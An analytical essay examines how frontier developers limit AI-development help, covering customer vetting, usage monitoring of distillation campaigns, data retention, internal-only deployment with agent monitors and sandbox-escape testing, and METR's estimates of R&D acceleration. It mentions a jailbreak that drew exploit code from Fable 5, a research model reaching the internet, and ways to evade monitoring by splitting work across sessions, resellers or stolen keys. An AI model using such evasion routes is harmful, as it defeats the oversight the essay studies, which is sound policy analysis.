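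The clause's main weakness is the word "competing". Read broadly, it covers many ordinary customers whom Anthropic surely wants to keep, such as a bank that trains its own customer service model and no longer has to pay for Claude in that role. Few people would call the bank an AI rival. But a narrow reading leaves out the start-up that will be a serious competitor in a year. The clause also doesn't match the filter, because a company could break the terms by building a small, cheap model without ever asking for help with frontier development.

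In August 2025 WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for violating its terms of service. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice, and Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI had not hidden its identity and was plainly a competitor, but the two companies still disagreed about what it was using Claude for. Vetting at the start of the contract would not have settled that disagreement.

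Closing an account for breaking the clause also doesn't take back the code the customer already has. The clause binds only those who agreed to it, so it does little about people who buy access from a reseller or open an account under a false name.

### A sketch of a possible programme

The scheme in this table is a sketch, and no company runs it. Most of its parts come from existing programmes, but its numbers are illustrative. It assumes that a filter blocks help with distributed training and special-purpose kernels for everyone except approved customers.

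| Applicant | Main evidence | Access | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Identity of the lead researcher, confirmation from the university | Full help for projects below 5,000 chip-days | After a year, or when the lead researcher leaves |
| Safety laboratory | Published research, lists of funders and clients | Full help for named projects, including larger ones | With each project |
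| Start-up | Ownership records, chip contracts, product plans | Full help below 20,000 chip-days | After six months, or when the owners change |
| Rival developer | Public record of training frontier models | The model with its filter, plus access for safety tests | At a yearly review of its status |

For the university group, the developer can leave some of the vetting to the institution. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan in which a principal investigator, the researcher who leads a laboratory, passes verification and then adds the laboratory's other members. *Know Your Scientist* likewise relies on the hiring, training and ethics reviews that research institutions already carry out. But ethics and biosafety committees look for harm to patients, animals and the public, and few would ask whether training code might help an AI company. They may not know that a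 doctoral student works for one two days a week, so the developer would have to ask about outside jobs in the application.

A safety laboratory needs more generous limits, because some methods must be tested on large models before anyone can trust them. If the laboratory works under contract for a frontier developer, the sketch could include the rule that cybersecurity firms follow when they serve clients. The laboratory's own staff would use the model and could hand over a finished safety report, but not the training code. This rule would be awkward for a laboratory whose main result is a safer way to train models, because it wants other developers to adopt that code. Such a laboratory would need an exception, which could also benefit a rival.

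The start-up is the hardest of the four to place. It may adapt small models for law firms today, but after its next funding round it could rent 10,000 chips, or one of the rivals on the list could buy it. A six-month approval with a chip limit would restrict its future access, but the start-up would keep its old code and its engineers would keep what they had learned. Refusing every start-up that might grow would be safer for the developer but would exclude nearly all start-ups, so the developer has to accept some leakage here for the programme to be of any use.

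Refusing a rival AI company takes the least investigation, provided that the developer first publishes a definition of what counts as a rival. The definition might include any company that has used more than a million chip-days on one training run in the past year. Applied consistently, this definition could also include the large technology companies that sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Anthropic would then have to restrict some of its most important business partners or grant them an exception, and an exception would make the programme look more like a commercial arrangement than a safety measure.

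### The order of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to sort its customers by nationality. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the company 90 minutes to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to the letter, which RUSI quotes, the order applied inside and outside the United States and expressly included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) described the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

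The grounds were unrelated to AI development work. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply code to exploit one. Anthropic maintained that the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to its Mythos-class models.

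Anthropic shut off everyone's access because its controls could not distinguish Americans from foreigners. An internet address or payment card roughly indicates where a customer is, but is weak evidence of citizenship. The order covered a French engineer in Boston but not an American in Paris. Company accounts made the problem worse, since thousands of employees may share one contract and Anthropic had no record of their citizenship. It could not collect that information in an hour and a half. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data.

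On 26 June, after two weeks without access, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the stronger model, for a limited set of vetted American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the general public the next day with a new classifier and no nationality check. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

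The government seems to have tried a gentler version with OpenAI that same month. HSF Kramer cites press reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations while officials evaluated security concerns. Few details are public. Approving customers before launch at least avoids taking away a tool they have already built into their work. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the Anthropic order because its Canadian teams had lost access.

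A developer can only sort customers by facts it has collected, and collecting them is much easier for a few hundred organisations than for millions of people. Nationality would be a poor criterion for restricting AI development work. Under the June order as written, American engineers at OpenAI and Google could have kept using Fable 5, while some of Anthropic's own researchers could not. A list of companies would work better, though it would still miss a rival that used someone else's account.

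Better identity records could also prolong a government order to cut off foreign users, which a developer may not want. In June, Anthropic did not know every user's nationality, so complying with the order meant cutting off American businesses too. This gave the government a reason to resolve the matter quickly. If Anthropic had been able to disconnect only foreign users, the order might have lasted longer.

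## What can usage monitoring find that a single request does not show?

Usage monitoring searches the records of many sessions and accounts over weeks or months. Vetting mostly happens before a customer gets access, and a request classifier evaluates only one exchange at a time.

A team can build a training system from requests that each look like ordinary programming. Suppose a start-up wants to train a large language model. On Monday an engineer asks for a program that reads millions of text files and removes duplicates. On Wednesday a colleague asks how to split a large table of numbers across several machines and combine the partial results. The next week someone asks for code that saves the progress of a long calculation every hour and resumes it after a machine fails. Search companies remove duplicates, weather forecasters split calculations across machines, and any laboratory may need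 to resume a failed job. But together, the three programs the start-up requested make up much of a training system.

An agent that opened the finished code could trigger the Fable 5 filter. But if the engineers work in separate sessions that each contain one part, the filter never checks the whole system at once. The engineers might not be trying to hide anything, since software teams normally divide work this way.

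Anthropic has also seen other kinds of misuse that a single request did not reveal. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic received variations tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a group of dating apps on which Claude played about three quarters of the people. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companionship app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

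### What a monitor can combine

Two accounts probably belong to one organisation if they are paid for with the same card, connect from the same internet address and send requests at the same times. Combined volume matters too, because a thousand accounts with modest traffic may add up to a very large project.

Other signals come from the work itself. When an agent works on a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history, the files it opens pass through the developer's servers. They may include the settings for a training run, which usually specify the number of servers and the number of accelerators in each. If a file lists 2,500 servers with eight accelerators each, the run needs 20,000 chips. A developer that had approved the customer for 5,000 chip-days could calculate that the run would use up the allowance in six hours. The developer can't see its customers' hardware,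 and these settings partly make up for that. However, an engineer at the company might fill in the real number later on her own machines, or plan for chips that the company never rents.

Weak signals can add up to strong evidence. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a restricted project, and a signal is 30 times as common among those accounts as among the rest. An account that shows this signal has only a 0.3% chance of belonging to a restricted project. With a second signal of the same strength the chance is 8%, and with a third it is 73%.

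That calculation multiplies the three factors of 30, which is correct only if the signals are independent within each group, and often they aren't. Anyone who runs calculations on thousands of chips, including a weather service, also needs code that recovers from failures and tools that track many machines. Once the monitor has found that a customer uses thousands of chips, the other two signals add little. Three signals from different sources, such as the code, the payment records and the company's public job advertisements, would be stronger evidence.

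Anthropic says it blocks flagged requests and bans the accounts behind them when it is confident they belong to a distillation campaign. It tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation first, because banning them one at a time leaves the rest of the network running. If the signs are weaker, such as possible reselling of access, its systems can require users to verify their identity, and they ban accounts that fail. Anthropic also sets tighter usage limits for people who keep trying, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

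For AI development work, a warning or a question would often be a better first step. A customer whose code mentions 20,000 chips may have a good explanation, such as selling cluster management software to other companies, while a customer with a stolen credit card has none. The developer could ask for a contract or a project description and restrict only the relevant work until the customer answers.

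### How Anthropic found the distillation campaigns

The closest real evidence comes from distillation, where companies have used Claude's answers to train their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It linked the accounts through internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and shared infrastructure. Some other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic traced those accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff.

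In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below are those counts divided by the number of days, and they assume that Alibaba and Moonshot were active throughout the three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
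| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Individual accounts could look ordinary even though the totals were enormous. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or fewer than 860 per account, which a programmer with a few busy agents could send. Xiaomi spread its requests over more than 1,500 accounts, which sent an average of about 13 a day each, an unremarkable number even for someone typing by hand. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reported that the Alibaba accounts also shared a fixed prompt, which allowed Anthropic to attribute the activity to one coordinated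 effort.

Anthropic made these attributions itself and has a commercial interest in them. Two days before the September report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's reports, which gives the attributions some outside support. But the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American companies, so that support isn't fully independent.

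The September report also shows that a developer can recognise AI development work in its records, at least once it is looking closely at an account. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to build internal infrastructure for model development, create practice environments for training, and advance its research on model architecture. Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training data, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. But these companies had already broken Anthropic's rules through fraudulent accounts, distillation and use from an unsupported region, so Anthropic didn't have to find them by their architecture research or decide whether that research would have been acceptable from someone else.

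### The claim of a 90% to 99% cut

On 12 October Anthropic announced that new protections had reduced by 90% to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers collected. Claude writes out this reasoning before it answers, and it is especially useful for training another model. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning, and CNN Chile reported that on some days the amount was too small to measure. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours.

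This is a large improvement, but the figure doesn't include Claude's final answers, which a distiller can still collect and train on. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* pointed out that the estimate rests on Anthropic's internal evaluations. A company can't easily count extraction that it has failed to recognise. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences.

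Part of the reduction came from changing what customers can do with the reasoning, rather than from detecting who they are. Anthropic sends the encrypted reasoning back to the customer's software so that Claude can use it in the next turn. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on several recent models, accounts created since 31 August cannot edit the earlier conversation around that reasoning. On Fable 5.2, the rule applies to every account. Most customers don't need to read the reasoning, so Anthropic can protect it and still sell them a useful product.

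Training code can't be protected in a similar way. An engineer who asks for a kernel has to receive code she can run. The developer can refuse to write it or give her a worse version, but it can't encrypt the part that helps a rival.

### Why a small research team is harder to find

A company distilling a model needs a great many examples, each worth about as much as the last. If it wanted ten million exchanges and Anthropic bans its accounts after two hours, it has collected only a small fraction of them. An AI researcher may need only one good answer, which she still has after a ban.

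The difference in volume is just as large. Suppose five engineers each have 200 exchanges a day with Claude for 60 working days. They produce 60,000 exchanges, as many as Alibaba's campaign produced in half an hour at its peak. They may also work from one genuine company account with a valid card, in which case monitoring would find no false identities or connected accounts and could detect the project only from their code.

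Monitoring should therefore detect long engineering projects more easily than short theoretical discussions. A team building training infrastructure works in the same repository for months, and its agents repeatedly open files that show the project's purpose and size. A researcher with an idea for a new architecture might discuss it in abstract mathematics for one afternoon, which leaves a monitor almost nothing to combine. If the idea works, it could still save more computing power than the infrastructure project.

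The distillation campaigns do suggest how a developer could link accounts to one organisation. A rival that split its engineering among 50 supposedly separate customers would still have to coordinate their work, and it might reuse payment cards, internet addresses or distinctive pieces of code. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not available to the general public. That fits the idea that monitoring is easier when the developer first limits who can open an account, although the distillers may have found the public models good enough.

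### The 30-day record

Monitoring that links requests across weeks requires a record of them. Before Fable 5, some business customers had zero data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under this arrangement, automated checks analyse prompts and answers and then discard them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. The rule did not affect ordinary consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

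Usage monitoring can find misuse that is spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. A check that keeps no record of earlier attempts can't detect this pattern. Larger operations such as espionage are spread over even more requests.

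Thirty days is enough to catch a burst of activity but short for a research project. If a team builds a training system over six months, the record never covers more than about a month of that work, apart from conversations kept because they were flagged earlier. The developer could keep a brief summary of each account for longer, such as the largest number of chips specified in its code each month. But the summary would also be sensitive, and a customer might object to it nearly as much as to the full record.

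Many customers in regulated industries objected to the original data retention rule. Some hold privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, and the law limits who may see them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* recounts that others told Anthropic they have to notify all their customers and change their contracts if another company stores their data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* noted that Anthropic dropped the rule less than three months after introducing it.

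### Monitoring inside the customer's storage

Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers. The record of prompts and answers can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that record and flag signs of serious misuse to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't require its employees to read the material. It charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage and has to find people to handle the flags.

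In August, OpenAI announced a system with a similar purpose called Private Safety Processing. According to CX Today, it lets OpenAI monitor use of its frontier models without retaining customers' prompts and outputs.

In November Anthropic's system was still in private beta, with customers including Salesforce and Stripe. Help Net Security reported that eligible customers could keep using zero data retention until they adopted the system, while others remained under the 30-day rule. Anthropic had therefore temporarily given up, for some of its largest customers, the stored record it had described as necessary in June.

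The design suits cases in which the customer and Anthropic want the same thing. A bank wants to know if a criminal has stolen its login details or if an employee is using Claude to attack another company, so it has good reason to investigate a flag. But if the restricted activity is AI development, the customer may have ordered it. If Anthropic told a rival's security team that the company's engineers appeared to be training a frontier model, the team would learn nothing new and the company would have no reason to stop.

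To enforce a limit on AI development, Anthropic would have to receive at least some of these flags itself. It could ask for only a brief notice that the account's code refers to more chips than its approval allows, which would reveal much less than the code does. However, a customer who controls the storage and the keys might be able to withhold or alter the record, so Anthropic would also need a way to check that it was complete. Anthropic could instead refuse the arrangement to AI companies and keep their data under the 30-day rule, but they would probably be among the customers most reluctant to accept that.

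### Resold and borrowed access

Monitoring by account works only if the developer can tell who is using the account. Resellers make this difficult by opening thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then selling access to people the developer would turn away. Anthropic reported that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced accounts that the company banned.

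An account in such a network doesn't correspond to any one user. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that did not disclose the connection. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A buyer of transcripts doesn't need an account, so the developer can't ban it. The buyer can't choose the questions, but its engineers can read any good answers about training infrastructure that the transcripts include.

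Resold access is a problem beyond distillation. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that cyberattacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The centre found that attackers paired these agents with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The warning concerned hacking, but someone who wants restricted training code could buy access from the same resellers.

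Stolen credentials are worse in one respect, because the account belongs to a real customer that may have passed every check. If a thief uses a hospital's API key to write training code, the developer may notice that the account's use has suddenly changed. It would probably not notice if the key belonged to a company that already trains models. Anthropic found that distillers most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up accounts. A vetting programme for AI development work would be meant to make access easier for much the same groups.

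Other companies' clouds and products also separate the developer from the user. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. A firm that builds a programming tool on Claude may send thousands of users' requests through one account. In an extreme case, Moonshot secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. Some of these customers were using Claude without knowing it and had never agreed to Anthropic's terms.

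A developer can ask other companies to help with monitoring, and Anthropic already shares technical signs of distillation with AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing information is easier for fraud than for AI development work, where it might amount to handing over a list of customers who are training new models. It also doesn't cover open-weight models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that these were approaching the leading American models in cyber ability, which gives attackers more options outside monitored services. A team could use Claude for ordinary programming and an open-weight model for whatever it wanted to keep private.

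Much of the work never passes through a model. An engineer can copy an answer, adapt it and run it on her own chips. She might take a method that Claude suggested for a 64-chip experiment and use it on 20,000 chips. The monitor would have an accurate record of the small experiment but no record of the large one.

### Watching a competitor's research

Better monitoring lets a developer learn more about its rivals. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In another case, DeepSeek passed requests from an employee of a Chinese technology company on to Anthropic. The requests revealed the full specifications and strategic aims of that company's main AI programme,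 though the employee almost certainly never meant to contact Anthropic.

The monitoring tools that catch a company using thousands of fraudulent accounts would also work on a lawful, paying customer that trains models, and could reveal its research. Anthropic promises never to train on business customers' data without permission, but this addresses only part of the concern. An Anthropic researcher who learned that a competitor had spent six weeks on a new architecture and then dropped it could avoid the same mistake without training a model on the competitor's data.

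Automated review reduces the number of people who see the material. But if a person has to decide whether to close a company's account, that person will still see some of it, and even a short flag may contain a secret. For example, a competitor could benefit from learning that a start-up is preparing to train on 20,000 chips, even without seeing any of the start-up's code.

The developer can also separate the reviewers from the researchers. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Eligible customers can add audit logs that show them this access. For AI development work, the company could also bar reviewers from joining a research team for a year or two. It would also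 have to keep their findings from executives who oversee both safety and product plans, which may be hard when the company is deciding whether to ban a major customer.

An outside auditor could check that reviewers had a valid reason for each access and that no findings reached the research staff. This would deter abuse, but an audit happens after the access, and a researcher who has seen a competitor's method can't unlearn it. An independent body that vetted applicants could also receive the flags and question the customer, which would be safer. But a start-up whose main asset is an unpublished training method might not trust that body with its code either, and could run an open-weight model on its own machines.

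## What happens when the strongest research agents stay inside the developer?

Internal-only deployment is the strictest access restriction because outsiders can't use the model at all. The developer keeps the model's full skill and doesn't have to filter customers' requests, check their identities or watch their accounts.

Keeping the strongest agents internal denies help to rivals more thoroughly than a filter can, because rivals can't reword a blocked request, borrow someone else's account or collect the model's answers to train on. Like a filter, it slows the rest of the field only if other companies lack an equally good model, and it doesn't restrain the developer. The developer's engineers can use the model to write faster kernels and put the saved chip time into training the next model, which may write even better kernels.

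The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's August risk report also covered Model 1, which was roughly as capable as Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company did not expect to deploy Model 1 widely, even to its own staff. A developer may therefore keep a model internal for a few months before releasing it, or never release it.

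### How much of the research do the agents do?

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own use of Claude in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figures cover the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

For the first of these, Anthropic built a prototype index using a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without a human. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

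Suppose an engineer wants a faster kernel. At AL3 she might choose the method, have Claude write each part, and test the parts herself. At AL4 she would ask for a faster kernel and review the result. At AL5 Claude would notice that the old kernel was slowing the training run, then write, test and install a new one without her.

Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to score Claude's role in its work. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning Claude at least collaborated on it. None of the measured work reached AL5. Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at any one time.

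The 26% doesn't measure speed, and it could rise without any change in how people do the hardest work. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month and Claude leads ten of them. The team then gives Claude 22 small jobs that nobody had time for before. If every task counts equally, Claude now leads 32 of 122 tasks, or 26%, even though the team does its original 100 exactly as before. The extra jobs may well be useful, but they wouldn't make research two or three times as fast.

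### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the speed of AI R&D directly. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) reports that they had benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, staff surveys and counts of code changes, and that they held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

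The main calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

After also weighing the interviews and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, adds that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty. On a simple reading, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0 in pace, so without it Anthropic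 would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model gave a far higher figure, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had given them little thought and because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

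The second reason is that faster coding speeds up only part of a researcher's work. Suppose she spends half of a 40-hour project writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for chips and interpreting results. If a model makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 22 hours. She works about 1.8 times as fast overall, and even instant code would only double her speed. In a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter reported from experience that faster coding let a team test more product ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

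METR's own estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved less on vaguer work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. This supports METR's caution about easily checked tasks. But Naam mainly disputes forecasts of how long a task AI can complete and uses little or no data from Anthropic, so the essay doesn't refute the estimate for that company.

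Even the low end of METR's range, 1.3, would mean that keeping the best models internal did not stop Anthropic's research from speeding up. During METR's review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on the industry to slow down.

### Limits a developer can put on itself

A developer can still restrict its own staff and agents, most simply by giving each only the permissions their role needs. An engineer who tunes kernels has to read some code and run short tests, but neither she nor her agents need to copy the model's weights or start a run on 20,000 chips. If she needs a larger run for one experiment, a colleague can approve it for that day.

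OpenAI made changes of this kind after a hacking incident in July that involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that a person or program holds permanently, whether or not a task requires them. The company had also isolated untrusted code more strongly and was improving its collection of security logs. Investigators can use such logs to find out afterwards what an agent did and who started it, though logs don't prevent incidents.

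According to Mint, an automated monitor at Anthropic checks every action its agents propose before they carry it out, usually within seconds. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reads the records afterwards and sends roughly 100,000 suspicious-looking transcripts a week to further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. That may be enough if the automated reviewers rank cases well, but Anthropic depends heavily on AI to monitor its agents.

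#### A review before staff get the model

Many safety checks take place shortly before a company releases a model to the public. By then, its own researchers may have used it for months. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment.

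In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no live connection to the internet. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it doesn't yet know how the model tends to behave. It has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandbox so that it can find weak points before a new model does. In the next stage, employees use the model for practical work, and OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Customers get access only in the last stage.

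The timing of a review affects the pace of research. If a company is strict only about release, its customers wait while its researchers keep using the new model. A review before internal deployment can delay the researchers too. But OpenAI lists using models as part of the research stage, so some of the work that speeds up AI development could presumably happen before the first review.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, like those aviation and nuclear engineers write. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and acknowledged that it is hard to be as rigorous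 about models whose behaviour changes with each new level of ability.

#### Stopping a job

OpenAI's monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Under the company's August rules, teams have to pause the training run or evaluation if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, Fortune (2026) reported. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

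Stopping the model takes much less time than deciding to stop it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A job also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For less clear-cut alarms, the August rules allow up to an hour before a pause. In Anthropic's August figures, each agent averaged roughly 45 decisions an hour, so a faulty agent could do a lot in that time unless another control blocked it.

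OpenAI has also stopped work for longer. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research systems, and it kept its largest planned run on hold afterward. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. These measures restrained the company itself, and its August post said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

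Still, two pauses totaling about 26 days have a modest effect on the yearly pace of research. A company that normally works at twice its old speed would average nearly 1.9 times the old speed if it stopped all research for 26 days a year. OpenAI's pauses covered only part of its research, so the direct effect would be smaller, though moving work to safer systems caused further delays. OpenAI was trying to contain its models and gain time for safety work, and a pause can succeed at that even if it hardly changes the annual total.

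#### Limiting computing power or model strength

A developer that wanted to slow its own research could ration the chips its agents use. Agents can propose and code far more experiments than people can, but each experiment needs computing time. If agents are limited to 1,000 chips and a useful experiment takes 100 chips for a day, they can run only ten experiments a day, however many they design. Better agents would choose better experiments, so the cap wouldn't stop progress, but it would remove much of the advantage of having 30,000 agents writing code around the clock.

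Anthropic already measures how it divides its computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called these figures conservative, because when work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. A published share lets outsiders notice if the company's priorities change, but it isn't a cap, and the total could grow quickly while the share stayed the same.

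OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different kind of limit, on the strength of the model. Companies could adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a stronger model. Each company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response of 4 December, gives the company's own figures for pretraining loss.

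Such a limit would restrain the developer in a way that internal-only deployment does not, because it would apply before anyone, including the company's staff, could use a stronger model. But loss reflects only pretraining, so a company could stop at the agreed loss and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at AI research. Kaplan wrote that a complete scheme would have to mitigate the drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

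### Who checks internal use?

The developer does most of the checking. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Members of both bodies can see confidential material and have the authority to act on it, but they belong to the organisation whose plans they might have to delay.

An outside reviewer can find errors that a company has missed or has little reason to look for. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey behind the company's conclusions about automated research. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

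METR disagreed with Anthropic again over the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might have crossed its own early warning threshold by then. METR could publish this view but could not make Anthropic change how it used the models.

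METR also could not publish everything it had found. It gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers can therefore tell that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

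Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The same reasoning led Anthropic to filter requests for AI development help, and it has some force, since a proven way to double the pace of research would be valuable to any rival. But the best evidence about a dangerous acceleration will usually also be the most useful for copying it. A government agency or another confidential reviewer could see the full report without handing it to competitors.

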